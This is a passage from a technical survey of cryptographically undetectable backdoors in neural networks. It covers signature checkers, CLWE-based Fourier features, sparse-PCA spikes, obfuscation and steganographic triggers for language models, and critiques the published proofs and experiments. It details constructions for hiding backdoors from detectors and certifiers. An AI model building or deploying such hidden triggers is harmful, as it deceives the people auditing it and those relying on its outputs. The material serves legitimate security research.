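The argument extends to larger sets of triggers. Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if a random set contains each input with probability ε, m adaptive queries hit it with probability at most mε. If the bank samples inputs at random, it needs 1/ε tries on average to hit the set. For ε = 0.001 that is 1,000 tries, and about 3,000 give a 95 per cent chance of a hit. A backdoor that reacts to one application in a thousand is therefore easy to catch, so the company needs an ε that shrinks exponentially to hide the backdoor.

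Srivastava also argues that a computational assumption is needed for triggers to be far more common in use than in testing, since a random set has average density ε under any distribution fixed in advance. But applications from customers who have paid the company don't follow such a distribution, because the company knows the set and can supply triggers as often as it likes. Keeping the set secret is therefore enough to hide the backdoor from a tester limited to queries, without that assumption.

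### A checksum with a secret value

A single secret input is of little use to the company, because a customer's real application will hardly ever resemble it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues begin with a construction that puts a trigger near every input. The model divides the input's coordinates into n groups and records whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. This gives n bits, which the model compares with a secret string v of n random bits. If all n bits match, the model outputs the sign of one designated coordinate. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's result.

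Changing the sign of one coordinate flips the bit of its group. For example, with n = 3 and v = 101, an input with the bits 100 needs one sign change in the third group. At most n + 1 sign changes turn any input into a trigger with the desired output, and every coordinate keeps its magnitude.

Each input matches exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible values of v, so the same query bound applies. The probability that m queries find a match is at most m/2ⁿ, so any feasible number of queries is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

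The checksum is weak because all triggers share one secret. Anyone who knows the groups can compute v from a single trigger. An observer who does not know the groups needs more triggers, but all of them satisfy the same n linear equations modulo 2, and linear algebra can recover those equations from a sufficiently varied collection. The company's first customer could therefore set up a rival service. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem for a backdoor that one secret value activates, and adds digital signatures to solve it.

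### Overriding the output with a signature

Let sk be the secret key that signs messages and vk the public key that checks signatures. The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable, which means that every efficient forger has only a negligible probability of winning the following game. The forger receives vk and may obtain signatures on any messages it chooses. It wins if it produces a valid message-signature pair that it did not receive, even if the pair is a new signature on a message that was already signed.

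Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues read each input as a triple (w, y, σ), where σ is the last n bits, y is the bit before them and w is everything else. From any classifier h₀ they build

h₁(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of the message (w, y), and h₀(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. To obtain the output +1 or −1, the company sets y to 0 or 1, signs (w, y) with sk and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits and leaves the customer's w unchanged. The construction requires no retraining or training data, but the company must control the delivered model. Kaneko therefore lists it under direct modification of the model, separately from backdoors planted through training data.

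For every training procedure, this backdoor is black-box undetectable if the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable. The proof turns any successful detector into an algorithm that forges signatures.

1. Run A once with h₀ and once with h₁, using the same random choices. The two classifiers agree on every input without a valid signature, so the runs are identical until A submits an input that contains one. If it never does, it gives the same verdict both times. A's advantage is therefore at most p, the probability that A ever submits a valid signature.
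2. B receives vk, trains an honest classifier h₀ and runs A, answering its queries with h₀. Before each answer, B uses vk to check whether the query contains a valid signature. At the first one, B stops and outputs the message and its signature.
3. Up to that moment, A has received the same answers as it would from h₁, so B forges a signature with probability p. B is efficient because training, A and the signature check are all efficient. Hence p is negligible, and so is A's advantage.

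The reduction turns any detector into a forger whose success probability is at least the detector's advantage. Strongly unforgeable signatures, like ordinary ones, can be built from any one-way function, so the theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist.

### Why seeing triggers does not help

B makes no signing queries, so undetectability uses only part of the signature scheme's security. The rest provides what Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call non-replicability, which the checksum lacks. Informally, seeing many triggers doesn't make someone better at producing new ones.

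The definition of non-replicability compares two attackers instead of requiring that observers find no new adversarial examples, because h₀ may already have some that anyone can find. Both attackers receive h₁, but only the first may also choose inputs and receive triggers made from them. Each tries to output two inputs within distance γ of each other that h₁ classifies differently, neither of which is a trigger the attacker received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is an efficient attacker of the second kind whose probability of success differs by at most a negligible amount.

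The published definition excludes received triggers only from the second place in the pair. An attacker could therefore request the trigger x′ for an input x and return the reversed pair (x′, x), which would meet every stated condition. Excluding received triggers from both places prevents this, and the proof then works as intended.

For the proof, suppose the first attacker outputs an input that contains a valid signature. An input consists entirely of a message and a signature, and this one differs from every trigger the attacker received, so the message-signature pair is new. The attacker has therefore forged a signature after seeing others. Strong unforgeability means this happens with only negligible probability, so almost certainly neither of the attacker's two inputs contains a valid signature, and h₁ gives the same outputs as h₀ on both.

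The second attacker can achieve the same result without being given any triggers. It replaces vk in h₁ with a verification key whose signing key it knows. It then runs the first attacker on the altered model and uses the signing key to make any triggers the first attacker requests. Except with negligible probability, the resulting pair contains no valid signature under either key, so it is also an adversarial example for the original h₁.

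If the bank catches a thousand fraudulent applications, it can block them, but it cannot use them to make another. A customer who has bought a trigger also cannot use it to make new ones to sell.

### What a reader of the model can do

A detector that can only query the model must find a trigger to tell whether it has this backdoor, because h₀ and h₁ give different answers only on triggers. An engineer with the full description can detect the backdoor by seeing the signature checker, but she still can't find a trigger. If an efficient procedure could use the full description to find an input on which h₁ differs from h₀, a forger who receives vk could attach the checker to an honest classifier, run the procedure on the result and read a forged signature from the input it returns.

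In a related construction by Srivastava, the model receives a pair (x, π), and its backdoor activates when f(π) = x. Here f is a one-way function with a trapdoor, a secret that makes f easy to invert. Anyone who holds the trapdoor can find a π that turns any given x into a trigger. But anyone who can compute f can choose π first and set x = f(π), which also gives a trigger, though not for an x chosen beforehand. The construction is therefore secure only while f stays hidden. A strongly unforgeable signature scheme prevents this shortcut even when the public key is known, because a forger cannot feasibly produce a valid new signature for any message, including one it chooses itself.

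*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, on the grounds that an attacker with unlimited queries would know the classifying function exactly. The engineer does not fit on this scale, because she can compute h₁ on any input but does not know which inputs give its exceptional values. Querying every input would reveal them.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of protection to transformers, the networks behind language models. Even a defender with full white-box access cannot activate the paper's backdoors, and so cannot evaluate the planted behaviour before deployment. A model's owner may therefore know that it contains a backdoor without knowing anything about what the backdoor does.

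In their theorem, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the checker from someone who can read the network, but they show that it need not make the network conspicuously deep. With signatures based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), a checker of depth four suffices, so a network that already has four or more layers gets no deeper. They left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* achieves both by obfuscating the network, but it assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too, a setting to which Bogdanov and colleagues object.

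### Signature backdoors in practice

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attached signature checkers to image classifiers and hid the signatures in small changes to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 92.29 per cent with the checker and 92.26 without it. On the larger ImageNet collection, it was 80.11 per cent with or without the checker. When the images carried valid signatures, accuracy fell to about 1 per cent on both collections.

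Extracting the message and signature from an image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it normally. The slowdown was greatest for the smallest network with a long signature designed to resist quantum computers. Since the program has to look for a signature in every image, a buyer who timed the answers might well notice something odd. This would not contradict the theorem, because its definition of a query covers only the output, not the time taken to produce it. Ngo and colleagues suggest running the extraction in parallel to reduce the delay.

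The definition also ignores evidence from stored inputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that, if a backdoor always adds the same change, a log may show that change recurring across unrelated submissions. A signature depends on the message, so it leaves no such repeated change.

Ngo and colleagues also use the checker as a watermark. The owner gives an auditor a set of images with deliberately wrong labels, together with signatures, and only a model containing the owner's checker reproduces those labels. In their tests it did so every time. They argue that further training cannot erase the mark because the checker is separate from the classifier's weights. That holds only if the thief leaves the checker in place, and a thief with the complete files could delete it. (When the checker is part of the network, most natural versions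 of the signature backdoor also survive further training by gradient descent.)

### Certifying robustness

The bank may want more than an accuracy test, such as a certificate of local robustness around every realistic application. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors make such certificates unreliable.

Suppose an ideal training procedure always returns a classifier h₀ with no adversarial examples near realistic inputs. Adding the signature backdoor gives a classifier h₁ in which every input has an adversarial example at most n + 1 bits away. Suppose also that an efficient certifier, using only queries, approves robust classifiers 99 per cent of the time and rejects classifiers like h₁ 99 per cent of the time. Treating rejection as a sign of a backdoor would make the certifier a detector with an advantage of 98 percentage points, which the theorem rules out. Any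 efficient certifier that uses only queries must therefore approve robust classifiers and their backdoored versions at almost exactly the same rate. The argument does not depend on how the robust training works, so it also covers future training methods.

In d dimensions, a typical input lies within about √d of the boundary between classes, so some adversarial examples at that distance are unavoidable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that their backdoors need a change of only about d^ε for some small ε. An honest classifier could still be robust at this smaller distance, so geometry alone does not rule out the ideal procedure.

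With the signature construction, the conclusion applies only to certifiers that query the model without reading its weights. A certifier that reads the weights can refuse any network containing a signature checker. The company needs a white-box undetectable backdoor to mislead that certifier too, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues construct such backdoors for particular training procedures.

Even for someone who can read the weights, an exact answer can be hard to compute. Take an application that h₀ refuses whatever its last n bits are, and set y = 0, so that a valid signature would lead to approval. Suppose an efficient verifier could decide exactly whether h₁ approves any input in a given region. The engineer could use it to check whether some approved input has a σ that begins with 0. If none does, the first bit must be 1. Continuing bit by bit, she would obtain a complete signature after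 n checks, without the signing key. Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness theorem shows only that some networks are hard to verify, whereas here a company can generate hard ones at will by drawing random keys, provided that the signatures are secure.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) observes that theoretical work has mostly studied whether adversarial examples exist, and proposes counting the queries an adversary needs to find them. The signature backdoor is an extreme case of the difference, because adversarial examples exist near every input but no efficient attacker without the key can find any that h₀ didn't already have. A robustness certificate for h₁ would therefore be wrong about which adversarial examples exist but still accurate about what such an attacker can find.

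### When wrong guesses give information

The bound of 2ⁿ queries relies on a failed query revealing nothing about the secret. Many backdoors lack this property, because a wrong trigger may still change the output in a way that reveals something about the secret. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) measures how much this can matter.

The defender has unlimited computing power and knows a list of H possible backdoored models, but not which of them it faces. It also knows the target class and a public list of candidate triggers. In each query, it applies one candidate to a fixed image and sees the predicted class. It must name a candidate that works on at least a required share of images. Every model on the list has a backdoor, so the task is to recover a trigger, not to detect whether a backdoor exists.

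Hwang and Seok construct two families of models in which each model has exactly one working candidate. Both families have the same success rate for each candidate on each model, and the same frequency of each class in response to each query, averaged over the list. They differ only in which models return which wrong class.

Two thirds of the H models in each family are labeled with binary numbers. In the first family, the wrong class returned by a numbered model reveals one digit of its number, so a few queries identify it. The best strategy needs log₂(2H/3) queries in the worst case. In the second family, the wrong class singles out at most one model from a group of H/3, so in the worst case the defender must eliminate them one at a time. The best strategy then needs H/3 − 1 queries when H is at least 12. If the defender learns only whether the target class appeared, both families require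 H − 1 queries.

| Possible models | First family | Second family | Only hit or miss, either family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

These growth rates stay logarithmic for the first family and linear for the second even if the defender is allowed to fail with some fixed probability below one. Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers to behave like the models in both families at the three sizes in the table. All 6,048 responses matched the design, so the exact numbers apply to the trained networks. These networks were at least 94.52 per cent accurate on ordinary images, compared with 95.09 per cent for the clean network they started from.

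A real buyer has no list of possible models. For that case, Hwang and Seok give a bound for random sampling. If a share ρ of the candidates works, then ln(2/δ)/ρ random candidates include a working one with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The defender must test each candidate on enough images to measure its success rate. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates work and every candidate's success rate is at least 10 percentage points away from the required level. About 190,000 queries are then enough for a 95 per cent chance of success, which is feasible only because so many candidates work.

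The hit-or-miss column describes the same search for a single secret input, with H in place of 2ⁿ. With the signature backdoor, that column applies even to a defender that sees the full output, because h₁ returns the same output as h₀ on every unsuccessful guess.

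## Hiding a backdoor from a detector that sees every weight

An engineer who reads the weights can spot a signature checker, because honest training never produces one. To avoid detection, the company must deliver a network with the usual architecture and with weights that honest training might have produced. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do this for two kinds of network by changing only the random numbers that go into training.

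The replacement numbers must look random to every efficient observer but also contain a secret direction, a change to the input that predictably shifts the finished network's output.

Networks that learn over random features suit this template. Such a network has one hidden layer, whose nodes compute randomly chosen functions of the input, called features. Training adjusts only the output weights, which determine how much each feature contributes to the final sum.

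### Shifting every wave by half a period

In the random Fourier feature method, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, every feature is a cosine. For hidden node i, the method draws a vector gᵢ of d independent standard normal numbers and a phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. The classifier is

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where the wᵢ are the output weights and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. One can picture each feature as a wave that crosses the space of possible loan applications in a random direction. The classifier adds up the waves at the customer's position and approves or refuses according to the sign of the sum.

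Moving half a wavelength along a wave turns a crest into a trough, so the cosine changes sign. Any odd number of half wavelengths has the same effect. The company therefore wants a displacement ω that covers an odd number of half wavelengths of every wave at once. In symbols, ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ = kᵢ + ½ + eᵢ for some whole number kᵢ and a tiny error eᵢ. Then

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + ω⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ + eᵢ) + (2kᵢ + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ + eᵢ)).

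For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1, the cosine is 0.809. If ⟨g, ω⟩ = 3.5, the shifted cosine is −0.809, and if ⟨g, ω⟩ = 3.501, it is −0.805.

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The errors alter each cosine by at most 2π|eᵢ|. If the squares of the m output weights add up to 1, the errors alter the sum by at most 2π√m times the largest |eᵢ|. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume that the sum for a valid input is always at least some inverse polynomial in d away from zero. The company can make the errors smaller than any chosen inverse polynomial in d, and therefore too small to undo the sign change, so the decision always flips.

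The backdoor key is ω, and adding it to the application triggers the backdoor. Adding it twice shifts every wave by a whole number of periods, which restores the original decision.

### Gaussian pancakes and Continuous Learning With Errors

For honestly drawn vectors and a fixed, sufficiently long ω, the fractional part of ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is almost uniform between 0 and 1. The company must instead draw the vectors from a distribution that keeps this fractional part near ½. Such vectors lie on thin parallel slices perpendicular to ω, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every direction perpendicular to ω, it is an ordinary normal distribution.

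In 10,000 dimensions, a typical ω has length 200, so neighbouring slices are only 0.005 apart, while the vectors have a standard deviation of about 1 along ω. The vectors' mean and covariance are therefore almost exactly the same as those of honest vectors, and methods that search for directions of unusual variance find nothing. A histogram of the vectors' positions along ω would show the slices, but in a direction just one degree off, they would blur together.

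The difficulty of finding ω rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang studied in 2021. A detector receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a vector of d standard normal numbers. Either z is uniformly random between 0 and 1 and independent of y, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret vector of length 1, γ is a scale factor, e is a small normal error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The detector must decide which is the case. For γ of at least 2√d and errors of inverse polynomial size, Bruna and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, a problem on which much of post-quantum cryptography depends.

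Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to ½, then discarding z, turns CLWE pairs into pancakes. If z was independent of y, the remaining vectors are still standard normal. If z came from the secret formula, they satisfy γ⟨y, s⟩ ≈ k + ½, so they lie on the slices for ω = γs. An efficient detector for pancakes would therefore solve CLWE. Bruna and colleagues kept the pairs with z near 0, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use ½ because the shift has to flip the sign of a cosine.

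A key of this kind would change every coordinate of the input, so the company plants the slices in a few randomly chosen coordinates and fills the others with honestly sampled normal numbers. With a million coordinates, for example, the key can have length 20 and change only 100 of them. The honestly sampled coordinates do not help a detector, since anyone could generate them. But the security then depends on a CLWE problem in 100 dimensions instead of a million.

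### Why an undetected model follows from undetected vectors

The reduction works as it did for the pseudorandom generator. Anyone given m vectors that are either standard normal or pancakes could use them as the hidden layer, complete the training and run a detector on the resulting network. Standard normal vectors would give an honest network and pancakes a backdoored one, so a successful detector would solve CLWE. If CLWE is hard, every efficient detector has negligible advantage, even when given the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

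The proof requires only that the output weights be trained efficiently, so it also covers methods designed to make that layer certifiably robust.

The backdoored network would pass even if the bank demanded proof that the company had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The bank would also have to make sure the random numbers were chosen properly. It could supply them itself, require a proof that they were sampled correctly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that proving the whole computation takes much more work than training, and that the approach mainly suits customers who buy only computing power. A bank that also relies on the company's expertise is harder to protect.

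Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms provide some evidence for the hardness of pancakes that does not involve lattices. A statistical-query algorithm has no access to individual samples. It submits a function and receives the function's average, accurate to within a set tolerance. Many common methods fit this model, including those based on means, variances or gradients. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite two groups who proved superpolynomial lower bounds for problems closely related to CLWE. No statistical-query algorithm can solve these problems with polynomially many queries and a tolerance that shrinks only polynomially, even though polynomially many samples contain enough information to solve them.

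These bounds need no unproved assumption, but they apply only to statistical-query algorithms. They don't cover methods such as linear algebra modulo 2, which recovers the equations behind the checksum backdoor and solves problems that statistical queries cannot. A routine statistical test is therefore unlikely to detect pancakes, but the bounds don't rule out a cleverer algorithm that could.

### Outsiders can do better than the key holder

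A customer can find ω by subtracting the original application from the triggered one, and can then make triggers for anyone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is the main way the Fourier backdoor is weaker than the signature backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more serious criticism, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They measure a backdoor's strength by a ratio comparing the best adversarial examples outsiders can efficiently find with those the key provides. For the Fourier construction, this ratio is below one, so someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides.

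Comparing lengths makes this plausible. Suppose an outsider moves the input by a step u of length r in an arbitrary direction. The average of cos(2π⟨g, u⟩) over normal vectors g is e^(−2π²r²), which is about 0.007 for r = ½ and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for r = 1. After a step of length 1, the waves' phases have almost no relation to their previous values, and the new sum is roughly as likely to be positive as negative. A few random steps of about that length should flip the decision, whereas the key in the example with a million coordinates has length 20.

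The undetectability theorem still holds, but the company would have little to sell, because an honest network of this kind would also have adversarial examples well within the distance that the key covers. A certifier that rejected the backdoored network at that distance would be right to reject the honest one too. The construction therefore does not show that robustness certificates fail against someone who can read the weights.

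### Sparse PCA

The other construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hides its secret in the variance of the weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse PCA detection problem, a detector must tell whether t vectors with d coordinates each come from the standard normal distribution N(0, I) or from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a secret vector of length 1 with only k nonzero coordinates. The second distribution has a "spike" along v, where its variance is 1 + θ instead of 1, and it matches the first in all directions perpendicular to v.

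A detector with unlimited computing power can search every set of k coordinates for the direction with the largest variance. Ignoring constants, chance alone raises the maximum over all sets by about √(k log d / t), so this exhaustive search reveals a spike once θ exceeds that value.

A simple, efficient method measures each coordinate's variance separately. A spike spread evenly over k coordinates adds θ/k to each of their variances, while chance alone raises the largest of the d measured variances to about 1 + √(log d / t). The method therefore works only if θ exceeds about k√(log d / t), which is √k times the threshold for exhaustive search.

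With d = 10,000, k = 100 and t = 10,000, the thresholds are about 0.3 for exhaustive search and 3 for the coordinate method. But there are roughly 10²⁴² possible sets of 100 coordinates, far too many to search. Ordinary PCA ignores sparsity and works once θ exceeds √(d/t), which is 1 here. For θ between about 0.3 and 1, the data contain enough information to detect the spike, but no efficient method is known. If k were 10, the coordinate method would have a lower threshold than ordinary PCA, and this range would run from about 0.1 to 0.3.

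The main reason to think this gap is real is its connection to the planted clique problem. In a random graph with n vertices, each pair of vertices is joined with probability ½. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The task is to tell an ordinary random graph from one in which someone has turned k vertices into a clique. With n = 10,000, the largest natural clique has about 20 vertices, so a planted clique of 50 is detectable in principle, but known efficient methods need cliques of about √n, or 100. Berthet and Rigollet (2013) and later Brennan and Bresler (2019) showed how to convert such graphs into vectors so that a planted clique becomes a sparse spike. An efficient detector for sufficiently weak spikes would therefore also detect cliques that no known efficient method can detect. In 2017, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues proved a lower bound for statistical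 algorithms on planted clique, so the evidence for its hardness is of the same type as for the pancake problem.

Sparse PCA gives a weaker guarantee than CLWE. Counting the edges of a graph detects a planted clique with an advantage of order k²/n, because the clique adds edges. That advantage tends to zero if k grows more slowly than √n, but only at a polynomial rate, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Backdoors based on sparse PCA can therefore guarantee only that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows.

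### A ReLU network with a spike

The network in this construction has one hidden layer with features ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and it approves an application if their average exceeds a threshold. The company draws the vectors gᵢ from the distribution with a spike along v. To activate the backdoor, it adds λv to the input, for some λ > 0. The extra variance along v makes the features larger on average, which can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

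Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use this to show that their template is general, and they do not try to optimise it. Their appendix lets θ stay constant while the number of features grows in proportion to d. A constant θ is too large if k is well below √d, because measuring one coordinate at a time would then reveal the spike in a large network. For the spike to stay hidden, θ has to shrink as d grows, and λ has to grow to compensate.

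Here too, the key gives its holder little advantage. If an input x has length 1 and is perpendicular to v, with λ = 3 and θ = 0.5, the variance of ⟨gᵢ, x + λv⟩ is 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5. Adding a vector of length 3 perpendicular to both x and v instead gives a variance of 10, because the input is longer. The average feature rises from 0.40 to 1.52 with the key and to 1.26 without it. A weaker spike, which is easier to hide, makes this difference smaller.

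### Networks that somebody has already trained

Both constructions apply to networks whose hidden layer remains random. Most networks in use have learned all their weights from data, and nobody knows the exact distribution of such weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by creating a known reference distribution. They add Gaussian noise to some of the weights in a trained image classifier's final layers and treat the result as the honest network. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus a sparse spike. Its trigger is a faint pattern that pushes the network's internal representation of an image in the direction of the spike, and the altered weights then steer the output to the target class.

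For a single layer, the reduction treats each node's incoming weights as a vector. Given t sparse-PCA vectors, one can scale them to the noise level and add them to the weight vectors of t nodes. This produces the backdoored network if the vectors have a spike and the noisy reference network otherwise, so a detector for the backdoor would also solve sparse PCA. The resulting theorem is that every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow wider, provided θ is of lower order than k√(log d / t).

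This condition is slightly too weak when k is about √d, the value Choudhary and colleagues use, because ordinary PCA can then detect spikes a factor of √(log d) below the stated threshold. A somewhat smaller k would fix this.

The extension to several layers has a more substantial gap, because each layer's secret direction depends on the random choices in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient algorithm can recover those choices, but their argument doesn't rule out a detector that notices the dependence without recovering them.

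The experiments used two convolutional networks (ConvNet and ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT) on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, noisy reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
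| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Three existing scanners, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had a mean advantage of 0.12 at telling the backdoored networks from the noisy references. This average ignores the sign of each difference, so it also counts cases where a scanner flagged more clean networks than backdoored ones as successes. With the signs included, the mean is about 0.05. The largest advantage was 0.5, which UNICORN reached in two of the nine settings. In one of them, it flagged five of ten backdoored networks and none of the ten clean ones. But ten networks of each kind is a small sample, and UNICORN did little better than chance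 in most other settings.

Counting mistakes on fresh images is a much simpler test and would have done better. On SVHN, the backdoored ResNet-18 networks were on average 9.1 percentage points less accurate than their references, whose accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points between runs. The test would therefore expose most of the backdoored networks. It is efficient, and the theorem allows the detector to use the data distribution, so these networks cannot be undetectable in the theorem's sense. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap was only 0.2 points, so the test would reveal little.

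The spikes in the ResNet-18 networks were also far larger than the theorem's threshold. For a ResNet-18 with ten output classes, d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, so the threshold is about 17, ignoring constants. The spikes were at least 419 times k, which is more than 9,000. In units of the noise level, the noise in each weight vector has a length of about 23, while the spike typically adds about 96. Anyone with the original weights could detect the spike by subtracting them and measuring the length of what remained.

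Choudhary and colleagues reply that θ does not grow faster than k across their architectures, which they consider compatible with an asymptotic condition. Such a condition sets no exact limit for any single network, but every spike they tested was hundreds of times above the threshold. It is therefore unknown whether a spike weak enough for the theorem to apply would still give the attacker a usable trigger.

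The tested attack also departs from the theorem by deriving the secret direction from the network's responses to an optimised trigger, whereas the direction in sparse PCA is random. Choudhary and colleagues argue that different starting points lead to different directions. This variation may be enough to defeat a practical detector, but the reduction does not prove that it is.

### Is a network with added noise a fair reference?

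In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem compares the backdoored network with an artificial one, because honest publishers release their trained weights without adding noise.

Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. In their view, whether a network has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. The noisy references agreed with the original networks on 97.2 to 99.97 per cent of test images, so a sound detector must not flag them. If no efficient detector can distinguish the backdoored networks from these references, any efficient detector that flags the backdoored networks will also wrongly flag the references.

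This is a good argument against a detector meant to be right about every possible network. The bank only needs to avoid false alarms on networks that honest suppliers actually deliver, so it could reject any network whose final layers contain unexplained noise. This would reject some harmless networks, but hardly anyone publishes networks of that kind. If the original weights are public, the bank can find the noise by comparing them with the delivered weights. Otherwise, it needs to know what trained weights normally look like, and the theorem does not establish how hard that is to learn. The result would matter more to buyers if suppliers had a reason of their own to add noise before release.

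### Directions that the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues try to avoid using an artificial reference. Any network that distinguishes two classes must have internal directions that separate them. They find such a direction for a chosen source and target class, make it sparse, and amplify it in the weights of one layer after training. They then merge this layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks unchanged. The trigger is an image pattern optimised to push images of the source class towards the target class.

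They tested the method on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. Across 16 combinations, the backdoored networks classified between 85 and 100 per cent of triggered images as the target class. Some of the triggers worked nearly as well on the unmodified networks. Adding the backdoor raised the success rate only from 96 to 100 per cent for one pair of tissue types, but from 0 to 89 per cent for one pair of blood cell types. Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class in any of the 16 combinations. Overall accuracy barely changed for most of the vision transformers, but for one ResNet-18 it fell from 93 to 84 per cent, which a buyer who knew the usual accuracy would notice.

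Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable, but say they have no proof. In the sparse-PCA results, detection is hard because the detector doesn't know where to look. Eggen and colleagues instead let the detector know the strength of the spike and estimate its direction, so it can easily measure the variance along that direction. But it doesn't know how much variance an honestly trained network would have there.

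The obstacle is therefore a lack of information about the reference distribution, not a lack of computing power. Someone who could train enough honest networks could estimate the usual variance, but Eggen and colleagues assume that the buyer lacks the data or resources to do so. This assumption is reasonable for the bank but less convincing for a large platform that screens thousands of uploaded models.

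### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* gives a much more general result by assuming that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks. They can train a network by any method, but they release only the obfuscated version. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that compute the same function. The supplier converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

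If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every training procedure of this form admits a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and also non-replicable.

Obfuscation alone would not hide the backdoor, because it hides differences only between programs that compute the same function, and a backdoored network behaves differently on triggers. A standard cryptographic argument addresses this difference by using a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits.

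1. Start with the honest network and add a branch that takes over if the generator, applied to certain input bits, outputs a fixed string r. If r is truly random, it is almost certainly not an output of the generator, so no input can activate the branch. The enlarged network then computes the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. (The honest program needs padding to the same size.)
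2. Replace r with the generator's output on a secret seed. An observer who noticed the change could distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which would break the generator.

Anyone who knows the seed can now activate the branch. No efficient observer can detect either step, so none can distinguish the final network from the obfuscated honest one. If the branch also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input, a customer who learns the seed from one trigger cannot make another.

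The paper extends the approach to language models. In a loan application, slight changes to the numbers can carry a trigger. Text has no insignificant digits to change, so the trigger relies on steganography, the practice of concealing a message in ordinary-looking text.

Bogdanov and colleagues object to honest models that contain obfuscated circuits, and they also point out that the constructions are too inefficient for practical use. The paper's answer to the first objection is that a supplier may want to obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets or private training data. Suppliers do have those motives, but indistinguishability obfuscation takes so much computation that they do not use it for their networks today, and a bank that received an obfuscated network could refuse it because it was obfuscated. If obfuscated models became common, refusing them would also mean refusing honest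 suppliers, and the theorem would then apply to the choice the bank actually faces.

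## Backdoors that cannot be detected even with unlimited computing power

A detector with unlimited computing power could detect the Fourier and sparse-PCA backdoors by searching for the thin slices or the spike, which honest weights almost never contain. In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this weakness by giving the trainer a secret about something that honest networks also contain. They prove that backdoored and honest networks then have almost the same distribution, so even exhaustive search gives a detector hardly any advantage.

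### Different inputs with nearly equal outputs

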